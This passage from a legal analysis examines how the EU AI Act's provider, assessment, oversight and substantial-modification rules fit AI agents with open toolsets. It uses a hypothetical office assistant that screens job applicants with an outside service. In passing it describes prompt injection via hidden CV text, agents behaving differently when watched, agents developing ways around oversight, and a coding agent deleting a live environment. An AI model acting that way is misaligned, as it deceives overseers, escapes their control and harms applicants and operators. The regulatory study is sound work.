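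The vendor does not have to provide this help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An exclusion in the vendor's materials can therefore keep the assistant out of the high-risk class, make the employer the provider if it hires with the assistant anyway, and release the vendor from helping. The employer then has the heaviest duties and the least information. There is a case for this outcome, because the vendor ruled out this use and an employer that cannot get the documentation has a good reason to stop, but it does not help applicants if the employer continues.

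The exemption is also oddly drafted. When the vendor has clearly specified the restriction, "this paragraph" does not apply, and that includes the sentence ending the vendor's status as provider. Read literally, the exemption would leave a vendor that forbids high-risk use as a provider of the system, alongside the employer. The rest of the exemption mentions only cooperation and documentation, so the legislators probably meant to lift only those duties.

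A disclaimer that is too weak to keep the assistant out of the high-risk class should not qualify the vendor for the exemption either. If the vendor's terms forbid using the assistant for hiring but its demonstration video shows that use, the assistant is high-risk from the start under the draft guidelines. The employer cannot change it into a high-risk system, so the employer does not become the provider under Article 25(1)(c), and the vendor keeps the full duties. If the employer becomes the provider in another way, such as by rebranding the assistant, the exemption still makes little sense, because it concerns systems that were not high-risk to begin with.

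The answer could change if a court rejected the Commission's broad reading of intended purpose. The assistant might then not count as high-risk despite the video, and the employer would become the provider by using it to hire. The vendor would argue that its terms of service clearly specified the restriction, and Article 25(2) does not expressly require its other materials to be consistent with them. A disclaimer that the Commission considers worthless for classification could then relieve the vendor of the duty to help. The Article 25 guidelines could prevent this by applying the same standard of consistency to classification and to Article 25(2). Schnurr asks for clarification of what form such restrictions should take, where they should appear, and what technical safeguards, if any, must support them.

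The exemption also depends on which uses the disclaimer forbids. Terms that forbid only "use in recruitment", for example, do not clearly rule out changing the assistant into a credit-scoring system. A vendor that wants the full exemption would have to exclude all high-risk uses.

### Tools found while the agent runs

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process "used or integrated" in that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements.

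Suppliers that release their tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they release a general-purpose model. For agents, this exemption can cover only part of a tool. A volunteer can publish open-source code that connects agents to a background-check service and be exempt, but this does not exempt the company that runs the service. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that web services are often free to use but typically do not come with an open-source licence.

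A written agreement is practical when the provider chooses its suppliers before the sale. But the office assistant found the background-check service in the middle of a task, and the service's operator may not have known that an AI system was calling it, let alone one choosing between job applicants. The vendor and the operator could hardly have negotiated an agreement after the assistant found the service and before it sent its first request.

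It is unclear whether Article 25(4) applies to such a tool. The assistant clearly "used" the service, but recital 88 refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", and the provider did not incorporate this one. Schnurr takes the recital as a sign that the duty may depend on the provider choosing to include the input. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot override an article, so a regulator could still insist on an agreement. The provider would then be in breach whenever its agent used a commercial tool without an agreement already in place.

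Schnurr recommends limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider for that system. Otherwise, he argues, duties designed for high-risk systems would spread to search engines, weather services and anything else an agent might call. A supplier could also exclude high-risk use in its terms, unless it already had such a contract and its marketing or other circumstances showed that it had accepted the use. The proposal would suit suppliers. It appeared in a CERRE series that had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although the views are Schnurr's own.

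The limit is sensible for a search engine but less so for the background check, which ruled out candidates. Schnurr suggests that the more an input affects a system's risks, the more information its supplier should have to give. But under his contract rule, the supplier of a tool found at runtime would not have to give any, however much the tool affected those risks. Even if the employer had become the provider and already had an account with the background check service, its contract would probably concern background checks in general, not the AI system now ordering them.

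Other ways of sharing information would work better for an open toolset. Schnurr proposes that suppliers publish non-sensitive information, such as a tool's purpose and main functions, and state which version it covers. An agent's software could check a published description before first calling the tool, but it could not check information shared only under a confidentiality agreement. Alternatively, the provider could limit its agent to tools whose operators have already accepted standard terms. That would satisfy Article 25(4), but the toolset would no longer be fully open.

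### Delegation between organisations

An agent can also pass work to other agents. Schnurr describes an AI financial adviser, offered through Google's cloud service, that combines four specialist agents for data analysis, trading analysis, execution and risk evaluation. Each agent in such a system may have its own model, and when the agents interact they can behave in ways that none of them does alone. If one company assembles and sells the whole system, the provider is still fairly easy to identify.

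The provider and deployer are harder to identify when the agents belong to different organisations. Suppose the office assistant sends 20 names to a vetting company's agent, which searches social media through a third company's service. The vetting company developed its agent and runs it, so it is both provider and deployer of that agent. Being based outside the EU would not exempt the company, because the Act also covers systems whose output is used within the Union, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. The employer is the deployer of its own assistant, but it does not obviously use the vetting agent "under its authority", because it neither chose nor controls that agent.

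If the vetting company has excluded recruitment from its agent's purpose, the inbox problem arises again, this time across two companies. The assistant's request puts the vetting agent to a high-risk use that nobody at either company chose. Under the draft guidelines, linked systems can count as a single high-risk system, but Schnurr finds it unclear how to divide responsibility between the providers of the parts and the operator that coordinates them.

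Information has to travel along the same route. The wording of Article 25(4) suggests that the high-risk provider should make an agreement with every company involved, but it may not know who they all are. Schnurr prefers a chain, in which the provider deals only with its direct suppliers and each supplier gets the necessary information from its own suppliers. The Act has few rules for agreements further along the chain, so these would depend on ordinary contracts. This suits stable supply relationships, but when agents find each other at runtime, there may be no contract even between the provider and its direct supplier.

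### The many-hands problem

Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", a term the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing in the 1990s. Several parties shape what an agent does, but none of them sees all the risks or is fully responsible for them. In the recruitment example, the model maker knows how it trained the model but not that the model will read CVs. The vendor knows how the assistant selects tools but has not seen the employer's documents. The employer knows the job and the applicants but may not know how the script scored them.

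The Act divides duties among these parties, but Gardhouse and colleagues object that it assumes each one can manage its risks with information from those before it in the chain. They argue that a company also needs the technical means to monitor and override an agent, without which it may have a legal duty it cannot carry out. They add that American software companies have sometimes passed risk management to their users, who had little practical control over the product. An employer that becomes a provider after ignoring a vendor's disclaimer could be in a similar position.

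They consider tool makers perhaps the hardest case, because tools are central to what an agent can do, yet their makers often have no role under the Act beyond supplying information by contract. They doubt that the AI Office's model terms would produce the cooperation that agents require.

Product law already deals with products that have many suppliers. A car contains parts from hundreds of them, and the manufacturer is responsible for the whole vehicle. The Act similarly places responsibility on a single provider. But a car manufacturer selects its parts, tests them together and can refuse a supplier that will not share information. The vendor of an agent with an open toolset can do this only for the tools it knew about at release, and an employer that takes over as provider can do it only for the tools it has approved since.

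## Can an agent be assessed before its tools are known?

Suppose the vendor's materials for the office assistant do not rule out using it for hiring. The assistant is then high-risk, and the vendor is its provider. If the vendor first sells the assistant after 2 December 2027, it must complete a conformity assessment before the sale. The vendor can test the tools it supplies, but not a background-check service that the assistant will find a year later. But it can limit in advance what any new tool may do, and check that the limits work. This makes much of the assessment possible, though the limits make the assistant somewhat less useful and checking them shows little about whether it judges applicants well.

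### Self-assessment and outside review

For recruitment and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, the provider assesses its own product, and no outsider has to see the assessment or the documentation behind it before the sale. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* consists of three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system, which includes procedures such as design, testing and record-keeping, complies with Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the assistant meets the Act's requirements. It then verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the assistant after the sale match that documentation.

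The rules are stricter for biometric systems, which are listed in point 1 of the annex. Under Article 43(1), set out on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, their providers can choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules the Commission can adopt in place of standards). If neither exists, or the provider has applied a standard only in part, a notified body must review the system.

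According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the notified body can demand more evidence than the provider's file contains, and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can examine the trained model only as a last resort. After approval, it audits the provider periodically and may test the system again. For many systems whose provider also made the underlying model, the European Union made the AI Office responsible for any outside review, although notified bodies will carry it out.

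Products covered by the safety laws in Section A of Annex I follow the assessment procedure in those laws, with the AI Act's requirements added. An agent that is itself a medical device would follow this procedure. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside review by applying harmonised standards. Under the Digital Omnibus, a manufacturer of a high-risk AI system can use that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for such systems.

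A general agent could fall under more than one assessment procedure. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the purpose of a broadly marketed product can include any feasible high-risk use. If an assistant can analyse video, its purpose might include identifying people by their faces, and the vendor would then also need to follow the biometric rules. The same problem could arise if the assistant finds a face-recognition service after the vendor has finished its self-assessment.

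The Commission can extend outside review to recruitment and the other self-assessed uses by delegated act, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Outside review would make the assessment more independent, but a notified body knows no more about next year's tools than the vendor does. However, its certificate can include conditions for validity, so it could, for example, approve an agent only for use with the tools named in the file.

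### Describing a system with no fixed edge

An open toolset first causes problems in the documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the documentation must contain, including the system's purpose, design, risk management, oversight measures and expected accuracy, along with signed and dated test reports. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form.

The provider must also describe how the system interacts, or "can be used to interact", with outside software. For an agent with 20 fixed tools, the provider can list all 20. For an agent that accepts any server using the Model Context Protocol, the complete answer is "any such server", which is accurate but gives an assessor nothing to check. The provider could instead describe classes of tools, such as those that only look up public information, those that receive personal data and those that spend money,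 and state what the agent may do with each. This arguably satisfies the annex, and an assessor could test it.

Other documentation requirements are difficult to meet for similar reasons. The documentation must give the versions of relevant software, but the operator of an online tool can change the tool without telling the provider. It must also describe third-party tools that the provider used or integrated during development, but this requirement does not cover tools that the agent adds later. A provider can specify some future changes in advance, and may then not need a new assessment when they happen.

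Nannini and colleagues recommend starting with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, which they consider the provider's basic task. Taken literally, this advice would rule out a fully open toolset for high-risk uses, because the inventory can be exhaustive only if someone closes the list of connected systems. The European Commission could add such an inventory to the Act's documentation rules without new legislation. According to its *Article 11* page, it can amend Annex IV by delegated act to keep up with technical progress.

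### How many tests would be enough?

Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must also test the system before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has set beforehand, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page.

Testing every sequence of tool calls is impractical. If an agent makes five calls and can use any of 20 tools for each, there are 20^5, or 3.2 million, possible sequences, which would take 37 days to test at one per second. With 30 tools, there are 24.3 million, which would take 281 days. Different inputs add many more cases. If each of the 20 tools had just ten inputs worth distinguishing, there would be 200^5, or 320 billion, combinations, and testing them at the same speed would take about 10,000 years. Even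 ignoring inputs, adding one tool to the original 20 creates 884,101 new sequences, none of which the vendor could have tested before it had the tool.

However, no one tests ordinary software exhaustively either, and probabilistic thresholds allow a provider to use samples. If the vendor runs 3,000 randomly chosen tasks without a serious failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, because at that rate the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. This result doesn't depend on the number of possible sequences, so having too many sequences to test rules out exhaustive testing but not statistical testing.

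A test sample must resemble the tasks the agent will do in use, but it cannot include a service that the assistant has yet to find. Once found, that service could affect every hiring task. If the service mixes up people who share a name, the assistant could start rejecting the wrong candidates in a large share of cases, however good its test results were.

The agent must also behave the same way in tests as in use. Gardhouse and colleagues cite *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise. A provider should therefore not treat a clean test record as direct evidence of what the agent will do after release. It has reason to make its tests resemble ordinary work and to rely on controls that work whether or not the agent expects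 monitoring.

Gardhouse and colleagues see another limit in Article 9, which covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. They argue that this may leave out harms from emergent behaviour and interactions that the provider did not foresee. This seems right for some failures that arise when agents interact, but less so for new tools. The vendor cannot know which service the assistant will find, but it knows that an assistant free to connect to outside services may connect to a bad one. It chose to allow those connections and can restrict them. The risk from unknown tools is in that sense foreseeable, and Article 9 requires the vendor to address it.

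### What would accuracy mean for an agent?

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page sets no minimum accuracy, though the provider must declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's rules on robustness and cybersecurity, but does not focus on agents.

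Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor measure for agents because it needs a clear standard of right and wrong. An assessor can compare an image-recognition system's answers with labelled pictures, or a credit-scoring model's predictions with what borrowers later did. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, so there may be no single correct decision. Consistency has the same weaknesses as accuracy and robustness because developers usually measure it as the variation in those scores over time.

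Their argument applies well to an open-ended instruction such as "help fill the post", but less well to the individual steps. The vendor can check whether the assistant read the qualifications on each CV correctly and applied the manager's criteria. It can also change only the name on a CV and see whether the score changes. These tests would be useful, but good results on each step do not guarantee a good shortlist. If a task has five steps, each 95% accurate, and the errors are independent, the assistant gets all five right only 77% of the time. The vendor would also have to say which tasks its declared figure covers, because an agent can do well at one task and badly at another.

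Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness a better fit because it concerns stable behaviour in changing conditions. Article 15 requires resilience to errors in the system's environment, including errors from interaction with other systems. This could cover a background-check service that stops responding or returns a record for the wrong person. But they find the article's specific measures narrow. It mentions backups and fail-safe plans, and for systems that continue to learn, it addresses biased outputs that influence later inputs. It does not mention agents that pursue their goals in unintended ways or cause harm together. They cite pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that colluded to raise margins, which a backup system would not have prevented.

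The cybersecurity rules have a less serious gap. They require providers to guard against prompt injection but don't tell them how. In prompt injection, hidden instructions in the material an agent reads make it do something harmful. For example, an applicant could add white text to a CV telling the agent to rank it first. Article 15 lists attacks such as data poisoning but doesn't name prompt injection, as Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*. However, the list is not exhaustive, and the same paragraph covers prompt injection by requiring resilience against any outsider who exploits a vulnerability to alter a system's use or outputs.

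### Checking limits instead of sequences

An assessor does not need to predict every sequence of actions if it can show that some outcomes are impossible or at least need a person's consent. Three limits could help: a closed list of tools, permissions that ordinary software enforces outside the model, and human approval for irreversible acts.

**A closed list** is the easiest to check. If the assistant could use only the 20 tools in its documentation, it would never have called the background-check service. But a manager who needed a new service would have to wait for the vendor to assess and add it, and the assistant would be much less useful for jobs nobody had planned. The assessor would also need to check that code runs in an isolated environment without internet access, because a script with access can call almost any online service. Even then, the assistant could combine its tools in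 new ways, as it did when it wrote the scoring script.

**Permissions** can leave more room for new tools. A layer of software between the model and its tools checks each call against fixed rules and blocks any that break them. Nannini and colleagues want this control outside the model because the model chooses its actions partly based on text, some of which an attacker can supply. A rule against sending CVs outside the company would still apply even if a sentence in a CV persuaded the model to send them.

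Rules of this kind are also few enough to list. If each rule permits or forbids sending data from one tool to another, 20 tools need at most 400 rules and 30 tools need at most 900, compared with millions of sequences. But the software must track the data through intermediate steps. Once a script has turned 200 CVs into a table of scores, the software may no longer identify the table as applicants' data.

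New tools could start with very few rights, such as permission to read public web pages but not to receive personal data. The assessor would then know before release the limits of what an unknown tool could do, and the toolset would remain open. But a new tool would be of little use in hiring until someone gave it more rights. If the employer can grant those rights, the vendor should assess the assistant with the loosest settings the employer can choose. Gardhouse and colleagues are concerned that deployers have light duties under the Act even though they control permissions and tool access.

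Permissions control what the assistant can access, but not the judgements it makes. The assistant may be allowed to read the CVs and run a script, and the script may then mark down anyone with a career gap. This would disadvantage many parents, even though every call followed the rules. Permission checks can therefore provide good evidence on cybersecurity, but the vendor still needs to test how the assistant evaluates people.

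A vendor that excludes hiring from an agent's permitted uses could also enforce the exclusion with permissions, for instance by blocking access to the applicant database, but this would not stop the agent from reading applications in a shared inbox.

**Human approval** lets an agent prepare an irreversible act but not carry it out alone. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. Mandatory confirmation might have prevented the deletion. Approval works with an open toolset, but it makes the agent slower and less autonomous. Someone also has to decide which acts are irreversible, including acts that use tools nobody has seen yet. A cautious vendor could require approval whenever a new tool would receive personal data or change anything. The background check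 would then have needed approval, because the employer cannot take back data once the service has it.

In the recruitment example, requiring a manager to approve emails would still miss most of the harm. The manager would see and approve five invitations, but would have nothing to approve for the other 195 applicants because the assistant sent them nothing. To catch this, the manager would have to approve the shortlist itself, after seeing who was left off and why.

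The most practical design may combine the three limits and vary them by task. The assistant could keep its open toolset for general office work but switch to a closed list of tools and approved shortlists when it handles job applicants. Its toolset would then no longer be open to additions for the work that makes it high-risk. The weak point is that the software would have to recognise when a task involves hiring, even if the manager has asked only for help with an inbox.

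### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, through measures that suit its risks, autonomy and context. The European Commission's *Article 14* page specifies that overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice unexpected performance, override its output and stop it "in a safe state", so a confirmation button alone is not enough. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify ones for the deployer to take.

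Gardhouse and Oueslati object that an agent acting on outside systems may have no safe state to return to. Suppose the manager stops the assistant after it has sent 20 names to the background-check service and invited two of the five candidates. The service still has the names, and two candidates expect an interview. The vendor could define a safe state more modestly, so that the assistant makes no further calls, loses its access to accounts and gives the manager a list of what it has done. This would limit further damage but not undo the earlier acts, so requiring approval before such acts matters more than being able to stop the assistant afterwards.

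Gardhouse and Oueslati also argue that Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, when overseeing agents requires technical support such as anomaly detection and automated logging. The article allows for built-in technical measures but still relies heavily on the human overseer. The website HumanXAI (2026) summarises an analysis of Article 14 by the legal scholar Melanie Fink, who finds that cognitive limits and automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output) make human oversight less effective. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this bias, but awareness does not give them more time. The assistant was meant to save the manager from reviewing all 200 CVs, which would take almost 17 hours at five minutes each.

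A manager who only skims the shortlist for two minutes may be blamed for it. The Act places duties on the vendor and the employer, not on the manager personally, but if a rejected applicant complains, both companies can point to the manager as the named person who approved the result. The manager may not have seen the script or known that the assistant had used an outside service, in which case they could not have prevented the failure.

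A vendor that relies on human approval should therefore test whether that approval works. In a trial, it could put ten well-qualified applicants among the rejected candidates and count how many the managers notice. If they notice only two, approval is a weak safeguard, and the vendor should not rely on it to make the remaining risk acceptable. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, though it does not prescribe such a test.

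### The state of the standards

Harmonised standards could settle many of these questions, including how to measure an agent's accuracy and where to place permission checks. A provider can assess a recruitment system without them, but must then document in detail how it met each requirement. The two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are developing most of the standards through a joint committee.

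The quality management standard is the furthest along. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. Three draft standards reached enquiry, the stage at which national members comment and vote, in May. They are CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity, whose enquiry opened on 7 May, and CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), whose first part covers logging. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists these three drafts, and another on human oversight, as still under development.

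| Standard | Subject | Progress | Relevance to agents and tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published | Covers the provider's procedures |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry began in May 2026 | The January draft took account of autonomy and adaptiveness |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry began in May 2026 | The January draft flagged open-ended code execution as a risk |
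| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development | Subject includes the oversight of autonomous systems |

Nannini and colleagues' comments on the January drafts show that the drafters have considered agents, but they do not settle how a provider should assess a tool that an agent finds while running. Most of the drafts were confidential at the time, so Nannini and colleagues described them only in general terms. When they write that a cybersecurity standard must deal with an agent's privileges, they are reasoning from Article 15, not reporting the draft's wording. They also note that recent surveys of attacks on agents came too late for that round of drafting. The drafts have changed since. Logging, transparency and human oversight were in one document in January and are now in three.

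The finished standard helps mainly with the first of the three self-assessment checks, which covers the provider's procedures. The vendor cannot use it to determine whether an assistant with an open toolset is accurate or secure enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that publication alone also does not create a presumption of conformity, because the Commission first reviews each standard against the Act. For cybersecurity, the Digital Omnibus offers another route by treating a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's requirements if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions there.

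Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to address agents explicitly. Their priorities are human oversight, the handling of personal data that an agent collects as it works, and what accuracy, consistency and robustness mean for open-ended tasks. The Commission could also cover some of this in its guidelines on Articles 8 to 15. Guidelines would be quicker to revise than a standard but would not create a presumption of conformity.

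Efforts to make up for lost time could delay such additions. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the final formal vote, in which case comments from the enquiry wait for the next version. Nannini and colleagues report that this fast track covers six of the most delayed drafts. If one of these drafts doesn't adequately cover tools that an agent finds at runtime, a member could point this out during the enquiry, but the first edition could still be published without the correction.

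## When does a changed agent need a new assessment?

A conformity assessment describes an agent as it was when it was assessed. Afterwards, the vendor of the office assistant may replace its model, the employer may connect new tools, and the assistant may store notes from one task and use them in the next. The vendor has to repeat the assessment only after a substantial modification. This rule works reasonably well for an update with a date and a version number, but badly when an agent's behaviour changes gradually, because the vendor may not be able to tell when the changes add up to a substantial modification.

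### The elements of a substantial modification

The definition in Article 3(23) has four elements, all of which must be present. The Digital Omnibus did not amend it.

- Something changes in the AI system. The definition does not say who must make the change, so it could include a tool that the agent connected by itself.
- The change comes after the system has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
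- The change affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

"Affects" is a broad word. Schnurr points out that the definition covers changes in either direction, so even a change that takes a system out of the high-risk class could be a substantial modification. Under a literal reading, an update that makes the assistant more accurate might also qualify, because the accuracy figure in its instructions would no longer be right. Schnurr suggests a narrower test based on whether performance has changed significantly or new functions bring new or greater risks.

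A substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. Article 43(4) requires this even if nobody sells the modified version and the current deployer just keeps using it. Anyone other than the original provider who makes such a change becomes the provider.

The second assessment can be smaller than the first. Schnurr cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. For an agent, though, those aspects are hard to identify, because a new tool can combine with every old one. The vendor may have to retest tasks that seem unrelated to the new tool.

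### Changes the provider planned in advance

Article 43(4) also contains an exemption for systems that continue to learn after the sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For example, the vendor of a CV-ranking system might document that it will update the system every month from recruiters' feedback, and that no update may move the gap between men's and women's selection rates by more than two percentage points. The exemption then covers only updates within that limit, which need no new assessment.

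An agent that picks up new tools does not obviously "learn", because its model can stay the same. This matters less because Article 3(23) already excludes foreseen and planned changes for every kind of system. But Article 43(4) requires more foresight than Article 3(23). On a literal reading of Article 3(23), the vendor could write that "the assistant may connect to any tool" and claim to have foreseen all of them. Article 43(4) covers only changes whose effect on performance the provider has also determined, and the vendor cannot determine that effect for a service it knows nothing about.

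The stricter reading is more convincing, because under the looser one a single sentence in the documentation would exempt every later tool. Nannini and colleagues also take the stricter view, holding that the provider must have foreseen, tested, documented and assessed the risk of any behaviour that counts as anticipated. Even under the looser reading, a harmful tool would not be lawful, because a high-risk system has to meet the requirements throughout its life and the vendor would have to correct an assistant that no longer met them.

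The provider therefore has what Schnurr calls a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad assessment costs more at the start but covers more later changes, while a narrow one shifts some of the cost of reassessment to customers who alter the product. For example, if the first assessment covered tools that may only read public web pages, connecting another such tool would be a planned change, but giving that tool applicants' data would not.

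### The Blue Guide test and gradual change

The idea of a substantial modification comes from general EU product law. The Blue Guide is not binding, but Nannini and colleagues report that national authorities rely on it heavily. Its 2022 edition has a test for software, under which an update creates a new product if three conditions all hold:

1. The update changes the product's original functions, type or performance, and the manufacturer did not anticipate this in the initial risk assessment.
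2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
3. Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

An update that does not affect compliance can count as ordinary maintenance.

Suppose the vendor releases a second version of the assistant that can interview candidates by voice. The change has a release date, and an assessor can compare the two versions. Suppose instead that the assistant keeps notes on which candidates managers preferred, and that each month these notes lower the scores of applicants with career gaps by another half a point out of 100. Nobody would notice the change in any one month. After a year the difference is six points, and a parent returning to work could miss the shortlist because of it.

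Nannini and colleagues argue that gradual change of this kind does not clearly fit any of the three conditions. No single event can be called the modification. The agent may no longer behave as the original risk assessment describes. Because the same copy keeps running, it is unclear whether anyone has made it available again. They consider this mismatch "the deepest structural tension in the current regulatory framework".

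The last of these difficulties is the least serious, because Article 43(4) applies whether or not anyone distributes the modified system. The Act also omits the Blue Guide's condition about increased risk, so the only test is whether the change affects compliance or purpose. The remaining problem is which earlier version the vendor should compare against. If it compares each month's assistant with the previous month's, it will find a half-point difference every time and never a reason to act. It will detect the six-point change only by comparing each version with the one it originally assessed.

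Schnurr proposes that routine updates would normally stay outside the rule on substantial modifications, but the provider would check periodically whether many small updates had added up to one. He adds that regulators should weigh the benefit of these checks against the extra burden. For an agent that writes to its own memory every day, that burden seems hard to avoid, since there may be no individual updates to review.

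### Three kinds of change in an agent

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent can change while running. The first is anticipated adaptation, such as choosing tools from a documented catalogue or looking up documents during a task. This is not a substantial modification if the first assessment covered it. The second is continued learning, in which the agent updates its model's weights using data it encounters in use. This may be a substantial modification unless the provider planned and tested for it. The third and hardest case is emergent drift, in which an agent may find unexpected uses for its tools, build up a memory that alters how it works, or develop ways around human oversight.

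These categories cover only the changes an agent makes to itself. If a vendor replaces the model or an employer connects a tool, the change is a deliberate update and the ordinary test applies.

| Event | Closest category | Is a new assessment likely? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent chooses a listed tool | Anticipated adaptation | No |
| Agent or user adds a new tool | Anticipated adaptation if the provider assessed that class of tool; otherwise an unplanned change | Yes, if the tool was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose |
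| Agent accumulates memory between tasks | Emergent drift, unless the provider set and tested limits | Yes, once behaviour has moved far enough from the assessed version |
| Vendor swaps the underlying model | None, because this is a deliberate update | Yes, if performance changes significantly and the swap was unplanned |
| Agent finds a new combination of listed tools | Emergent drift | Doubtful, because no part of the system has changed |

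The category of drift fits the legal definition least well in the last row. When the office assistant used document search and code execution together to score CVs, it had the same model, tools and instructions as on the day of its release. It could have done this from the start, and only the request was new, so it is difficult to call this a change to the system. The better criticism is that the first assessment missed something the product could already do. In that case, the vendor failed to identify a foreseeable risk and should correct the assessment for that reason.

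Memory is different because the stored data has changed. Two copies of the assistant that were identical at release can treat the same applicant differently a year later if they have worked for different managers. One customer's copy might then need a new assessment while another's does not. Product law, which is organized around types and models, does not handle this well.

### Small changes to recruitment software

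Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the system for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a set of competencies. The HR department then starts using it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, Schnurr considers them likely to be a substantial modification. The system now has a second use listed in Annex III, as well as untested data and functions.

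He then takes the changes apart into four milder variants and leaves the answers open.

The retailer extends the system from shop jobs to every vacancy, without adding data or functions. It remains a recruitment system, but tests on applicants for shop jobs show little about how it ranks accountants. Schnurr finds the threshold for a new assessment unclear when a purpose grows within a single Annex III use. The wording of Article 3(23) favours a new assessment, because it refers to the purpose the provider assessed, not to the Annex III category.

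HR retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its performance between demographic groups. Retraining on the same kind of data is easy to plan for. If the vendor documented a plan for it and set limits on the shift, the exemption should apply. Otherwise, whether the agent needs a new assessment depends on the size of the shift, which the retailer can know only by measuring it.

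**New settings.** HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using controls the vendor supplied. This looks like a planned change, because a vendor that builds a control can hardly claim not to have foreseen its use. But the change is safe only if the vendor tested the whole range of settings. If it tested only the defaults, the first assessment was inadequate.

**A new model.** The vendor replaces the system's general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy. Of the four changes, this one has the strongest case for a new assessment, because accuracy is one of the Act's requirements. A new assessment may still be needed if accuracy improves on average, because a model can rank most applicants better and one group worse.

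Model changes matter most for agents, because nearly all agents run on models that their makers replace often. Providers commonly test a new version by giving it to some of their users and comparing the results. Schnurr notes that for a high-risk system already on the market, an authority could treat such a trial either as research or as deployment of a modified system, and deployment could require a new conformity assessment.

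### The missing guidelines

The Commission has promised to clarify these questions. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* says the Commission plans to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reports that the AI Office was to develop several sets of guidelines that year. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the guidelines on substantial modification.

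Schnurr wants these guidelines to include lists of changes that do and do not qualify, as the EU's guidance on medical-device software does. He also wants them to sort changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the organisation. He counts external tools, new system prompts and agent software among the system-level changes that may alter risk. This classification would at least prevent a provider from arguing that nothing has changed because the model is the same.

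The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, offers a possible model because its definition of a substantial modification has the same structure as the AI Act's. According to Schnurr, the test for an update under the Commission's draft guidance on that law is whether it introduces new ways to attack a product or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces practical guidance for manufacturers. The method would transfer to the AI Act more easily than the thresholds would, since an agent can become less fair without becoming easier to attack.

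### When no single system has changed

The definition also assumes that the system that changes is the one that causes the problem. Schnurr describes a hospital where this is not so. It uses four AI systems from different vendors, connected through its clinical information system:

- A risk scorer estimates each patient's chance of dying or having major complications within 30 days of an operation.
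- An anaesthesia adviser suggests doses during surgery and is more cautious with patients whom the scorer rates as high-risk.
- A ward monitor raises the alarm if a patient deteriorates, with a tighter threshold for high-risk patients and a looser one for the rest, to reduce false alarms.
- A bed planner uses the monitor's output to help allocate beds and decide on discharges.

The scorer's vendor now recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The vendor had planned this kind of update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the anaesthesia adviser and the ward monitor may receive scores outside the range their vendors used for validation. If an 80-year-old who used to count as high-risk now counts as medium-risk, the monitor applies its looser threshold and may raise the alarm later than before, even though the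 monitor itself has not changed.

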